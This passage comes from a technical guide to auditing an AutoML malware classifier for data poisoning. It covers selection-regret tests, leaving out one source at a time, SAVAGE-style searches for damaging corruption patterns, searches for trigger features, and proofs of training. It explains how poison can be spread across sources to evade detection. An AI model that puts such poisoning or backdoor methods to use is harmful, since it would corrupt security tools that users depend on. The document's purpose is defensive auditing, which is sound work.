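Here $n_A$ is the number of files that only A gets right, and $n_B$ is the number that only B gets right. In the first case, B's lead of eight files is less than one standard error, so the auditor has no evidence that the search chose badly. In the second, B leads by 4.4 standard errors, and the release should stop. With nine other candidates to compare against the winner, a limit of three standard errors would stop a sound release only about 1% of the time.

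The auditor shouldn't judge the attack by how far A's lead fell between the two sets of files. A won the search partly because its validation score was high, and some of that score was probably luck, so its lead should shrink on new files even without an attack. Trusted files may also contain a different mix of malware, which could change the lead too.

This test misses small differences. If B is better by 0.6 percentage points and the two disagree on 5% of files, the auditor needs about 12,500 trusted files before B's expected lead reaches three standard errors. The margin rule still applies, since the standard error doesn't account for wrong labels in the trusted set.

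### Comparing with a simple baseline

The baseline could be boosted trees with fixed settings, trained on the same files. If the model found by the search does no better on trusted files, the company should release the baseline, because submitted files had no influence on its settings. The two models still share training data, so a second baseline trained only on trusted files is also useful.

The auditor should also look for the cause of an excellent score. Auto-ViML scored 100% on the botnet dataset in the study by Saad and colleagues, who suspect overfitting. AutoGluon's 100% on ransomware depended on a timestamp. The auditor can remove the winning model's most important column and retrain. If accuracy falls sharply, an analyst should check whether that column would exist, and mean the same thing, when the product scans a new file.

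Saad and colleagues used 11 datasets and limited each test to two days. Longer searches didn't reliably produce better models. The tools differed significantly overall, but in direct comparisons only MLJAR's advantages over AutoKeras and H2O were significant. On a test of recognising people by their typing, which gives the model examples of only one class, the best AutoML tool reached 85.1% accuracy, while other researchers have reported more than 95% with hand-built models.

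One study that ranked AutoML tools recommends comparing several of them, learning how each works before trusting its output, and checking winning tree-based models for overfitting. It also suggests a shared store of features designed by security experts and continuous monitoring for changes in the data. This is sound advice for a baseline, but the study didn't poison any data, so a tool's high rank doesn't mean that it resists attack. Running a second tool on the same submitted files also leaves any poison in place.

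### Leaving out one source at a time

If the baseline raises no concern, the auditor repeats the search, leaving out one source at a time. Removing files usually lowers accuracy, even when the files are good, so for each source the auditor also runs ten comparison searches, each with the same number of files removed at random.

Suppose the company's files come from five groups of accounts, and the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of eight across random removals of the same size.

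| Source left out | Files removed | Change in correct answers on 2,000 trusted files | Average change after random removals | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | −21 | −14 | −0.9 |
| B | 5,000 | −17 | −11 | −0.8 |
| C | 4,700 | −4 | −10 | +0.8 |
| D | 4,000 | −12 | −9 | −0.4 |
| E | 300 | +29 | 0 | +3.6 |

Only source E stands out. Leaving out its 300 files gives 29 more correct answers, while leaving out 300 random files makes no difference on average. But the standard deviation of eight is estimated from only ten random removals and could easily be off by a quarter. If it is really ten, the difference is 2.9 standard deviations, just under the limit. So the auditor should run the search without source E five more times, using new seeds. Averaging those five results reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from eight to about 3.6.

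A confirmed result justifies quarantining source E, but it doesn't prove an attack. A partner with a faulty antivirus engine could do the same harm by accident.

An attacker can also hide by spreading poisoned files across sources. If E and D each contain enough poison to do the damage alone, leaving out either one changes little. If the auditor suspects this, it makes sense to leave out sources in pairs, which takes ten searches for five sources but 19,900 for 200 separate accounts.

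Retraining without a source may reveal a backdoor even when accuracy stays the same. As in the release checks, the auditor can run both models on incoming files and look for files that only the retrained model flags. If those files share an unusual string of bytes, that string may be the trigger.

### Finding damaging poison to inject

The steps so far check for harm that has already happened, but the auditor can also add known poison to see how much the pipeline withstands. Random errors are a weak test because they tend to cancel out.

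Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, present SAVAGE, a tool that searches for damaging errors automatically. It looks for patterns that a person can read, such as "change the label from malicious to harmless for small files that use a certain network function". It can also hide values or leave out rows that match a pattern. The search solves

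$$
\min_{P}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Psi\left(\mathcal{A}\left(M_{P,\theta}(D_{\text{train}})\right),\, D_{\text{test}}\right)
$$

Here $P$ is the set of columns that define the pattern, $\theta$ holds the range for each column and the probability of an error, and $M_{P,\theta}$ is the process that corrupts the training data. $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole pipeline, including data cleaning, and $\Psi$ is the resulting model's score on clean test data. The user limits the share of rows that the process may alter.

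For the outer problem, SAVAGE starts with patterns based on one column, keeps the most damaging few, and tries adding each remaining column to them. It stops when the damage no longer grows or the pattern reaches a set length. For the inner problem, it uses a form of Bayesian optimisation. After each test, it sorts the settings tried into a more harmful and a less harmful group, then proposes settings that look typical of the more harmful one. SAVAGE needs only the final score, so it also works on pipelines that contain trees or other steps without gradients.

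Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with random errors and two existing poisoning attacks on census data. The pipeline cleaned the data with BoostClean, an automated tool, and then trained a logistic regression model. The table shows the model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rows altered | Random errors | Back Gradient attack | Gradient Cancelling attack | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
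| 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Random errors in as many as half the rows had no measurable effect. On a diabetes dataset, SAVAGE removed values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 with a 10% limit and to 0.36 with a 30% limit. Error patterns that other researchers had designed by hand left the score at 0.88 and 0.87.

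Automated tools were vulnerable too. With half the census rows altered, the AUC fell to 0.32 when H2O prepared the data and to 0.40 when auto-sklearn did. In tests with smaller errors, H2O was never the best method, but its results stayed fairly stable, probably because it only fills gaps with averages and rescales the columns. These tests used both tools only to clean data for a fixed type of model, so they don't show whether poisoning changes which candidate a search selects.

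The alterations also covered a much larger share of rows than the 1.5% in the company's threat model. SAVAGE changes existing rows, whereas the criminal group adds new ones. SAVAGE also chooses its patterns by their effect on the test set, which an outsider can't normally see. Its results are better treated as a severe test of the pipeline than as a forecast of what the group could do.

The company could adapt the method by setting it to maximise selection regret. Each trial would then need a full model search, so speed matters. Zhu and colleagues save time by finding the pattern with a fast pipeline and then adjusting only the pattern's settings on a slower one. This way, the whole process took about 24 minutes on 30,000 rows of mortgage data with the slowest tool they tested.

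### Raising the dose

Once the auditor has a damaging pattern, it takes malicious files that fit the pattern, labels them harmless and adds them to the dataset before the software splits it. The auditor then runs ten searches at each dose of mislabeled files and scores the candidates on trusted files. The figures after ± are standard errors over the ten searches.

| Poisoned files added | Selection regret, points | Accuracy of the chosen model | Searches with the usual winner |
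|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 95.0% ± 0.1 | 8 of 10 |
| 75 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 95.0% ± 0.1 | 7 of 10 |
| 150 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 94.8% ± 0.1 | 7 of 10 |
| 300 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 94.4% ± 0.1 | 5 of 10 |
| 600 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 93.0% ± 0.2 | 2 of 10 |
| 1,200 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 90.9% ± 0.3 | None |

The auditor should plot regret and accuracy against the dose, with error bars. In this example, both curves are nearly flat up to 150 files and then bend sharply between 300 and 600.

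Regret is above zero even without added poison, because some candidate always scores slightly better by chance on the trusted files than the one the search chose. The auditor should therefore subtract the regret at dose zero. At 300 files, the extra regret is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.14, so it could still be chance. The loss of accuracy is 0.6 points, more than four times its standard error. If the company had set a limit of 0.5 points on that loss for its planned budget of 300 files, it should stop the release.

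At 600 files, accuracy is down by 2.0 points. Extra regret accounts for 1.2 of those points, so most of the harm comes from choosing the wrong candidate, and scoring the finalists on trusted files should prevent much of it. The other 0.8 points come from damage to even the best candidate, and fixing that requires cleaner training data.

The standard errors don't account for which 2,000 trusted files the company happened to collect. To include this variation, the auditor can draw 2,000 files from the set at random with replacement, recalculate the table, and repeat this a thousand times without retraining the models. The company's own files may already contain poison, so the first row shows results with no added poison, which may differ from results on clean data.

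The auditor should repeat the exercise with a trigger instead of wrong labels and plot the attack success rate, because a backdoor may leave the other two curves flat.

### Inspecting the winner

For a neural network, the last step uses the checks on architectures and weights described earlier. Boosted trees don't have the kind of hidden path those checks are meant to find, but they can still learn a trigger.

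The auditor can look for simple triggers by changing one feature at a time. With 1,000 features, ten values for each and 1,000 malware samples from the trusted set, this takes 10 million predictions, which boosted trees can make quickly. If setting one feature to a certain value makes the model classify most of the malware as benign, an analyst should check whether a working program could have that value. The auditor should also test the same change on a model trained only on trusted files, because unpoisoned classifiers have weak spots too.

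Triggers that combine features are much harder to find. Testing every pair in the same way would take about 50 billion predictions, and some backdoors would escape any efficient test.

### Which steps to do first

The table ranks the steps by cost, starting with the cheapest. It assumes that the company already has its trusted set.

| Step | Approximate cost | What it catches best | What it misses |
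|---|---|---|---|
| Check the records | Minutes of computing | Later changes and missing runs | Poison that arrived before the hashing |
| Re-score the leaders | Minutes of computing | A bad choice caused by validation data | Harm that all candidates share; backdoors |
| Train a baseline | One or two training runs | A search that adds nothing; leaked answers | Poison that affects both models |
| Inspect the model | Days of expert time | Hidden branches and simple triggers | Complex or cryptographic triggers |
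| Rerun the search | 20 searches | Seed-picking and unstable choices | Poison in the archived data |
| Leave out each source | 55 searches | Harm from one source | Poison spread over many sources |
| Inject poison | 60 searches for one attack | Weakness at the planned budget | Attacks that the auditor didn't simulate |

If a search takes one hour, the last three steps need 135 hours of computing. The company could do the first four steps for every important release and the last three once a year, or whenever it changes its AutoML tool or its sources. After a suspected attack, it should do the step of leaving out sources earlier, because only that step points to where the harm came from.

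### Proofs of training

An outside auditor may not be allowed to see the files or the model. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way round this. They let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, to its dataset $D$ and model $M$. It then proves that

$$
M = \text{Train}(D)
$$

for a training procedure that both sides know. Melissaris and colleagues built the first such proof for XGBoost. Their method doesn't repeat the training inside the proof. It takes the finished trees, works out which leaf each row reaches, and checks from the leaves upwards that every split was the best one available. The arithmetic uses a fixed number of digits to avoid rounding differences, which changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

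The proof for 100 trees on a dataset of about 30,000 credit card customers took 22 minutes on a fast local network, and the two sides exchanged 61 GB. On a larger forestry dataset, it took 53 minutes and 154 GB. At the rate for the credit card data, proving 64 candidates one after another would take about 23 hours and 3.9 TB. The company would also have to prove that it scored and ranked the candidates correctly. Its table also has far more than the 23 columns in the credit card data.

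Proving that a neural network was trained as claimed takes much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a proof system for network training, needs about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image classifier, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days. In the paper's own method, the company commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses the test data, and the company proves the model's score on that data without proving how the model was trained. For the main operations of a language model with 13 billion parameters, creating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. These two timings come from tests of separate components.

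A cheaper method is to replay part of the training. *OVIG* (2026) describes Proof-of-Learning, in which the company saves the model at intervals along with a record of the data in each batch. The auditor repeats some of the updates and checks that the results match, allowing for rounding. If someone tampered with $m$ of $T$ updates and the auditor replays $s$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

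$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{T}\right)^s
$$

If 10 of 10,000 updates are bad, replaying 100 at random has only about a 9.5% chance of including a bad one. Another approach looks for statistical traces of the order in which a model saw its data, but *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that such traces don't rule out undeclared poison.

All the methods that verify training check only that the company used the declared data correctly, not that the data was good. If the criminal group's 240 files are already in $D$, honest training produces a poisoned model and a valid proof. Verification would help against a different threat, in which a hosted service secretly added files or altered the model after training.

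Proofs could help a little more if they also covered data checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, which first proves the training and then lets an auditor query the committed data and model. For example, an auditor could ask how many rows appear with both labels without seeing any of them. Poison that passes such a check on visible data would also pass it inside a proof. For an internal audit of boosted trees, rerunning the training is simpler and takes much less computation.

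### Legal duties and standards

An audit may also serve as evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, calls for technical measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning (attacks on pretrained components) where appropriate.

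The paragraph describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set and doesn't mention validation data. But its broader rule, that systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance, should cover an attack on the validation set, so a company that protects only its training files would be taking a legal risk as well as a technical one.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems. The new dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page lists, are:

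- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

An ordinary antivirus classifier probably isn't a high-risk system. One of the Act's recitals says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A bank that uses AutoML to assess borrowers is much more likely to fall under Article 15.

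The law doesn't set a maximum poisoning budget or prescribe a test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist suggests keeping records of error rates and robustness test results, which the audit would produce. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC (2023), concluded that measures outside the model can make up for its weaknesses, although some systems using new AI techniques may be unable to comply at all. Source caps and a separately stored trusted set are examples of measures outside the model.

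NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its taxonomy helps auditors name attacks, and its AI Risk Management Framework includes guidance for organisations on managing faults in their data, but neither sets a pass mark for an AutoML run. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes controls on the quality and origin of data. Certification covers how a company manages its AI systems, so a certified company can still release a poisoned model.
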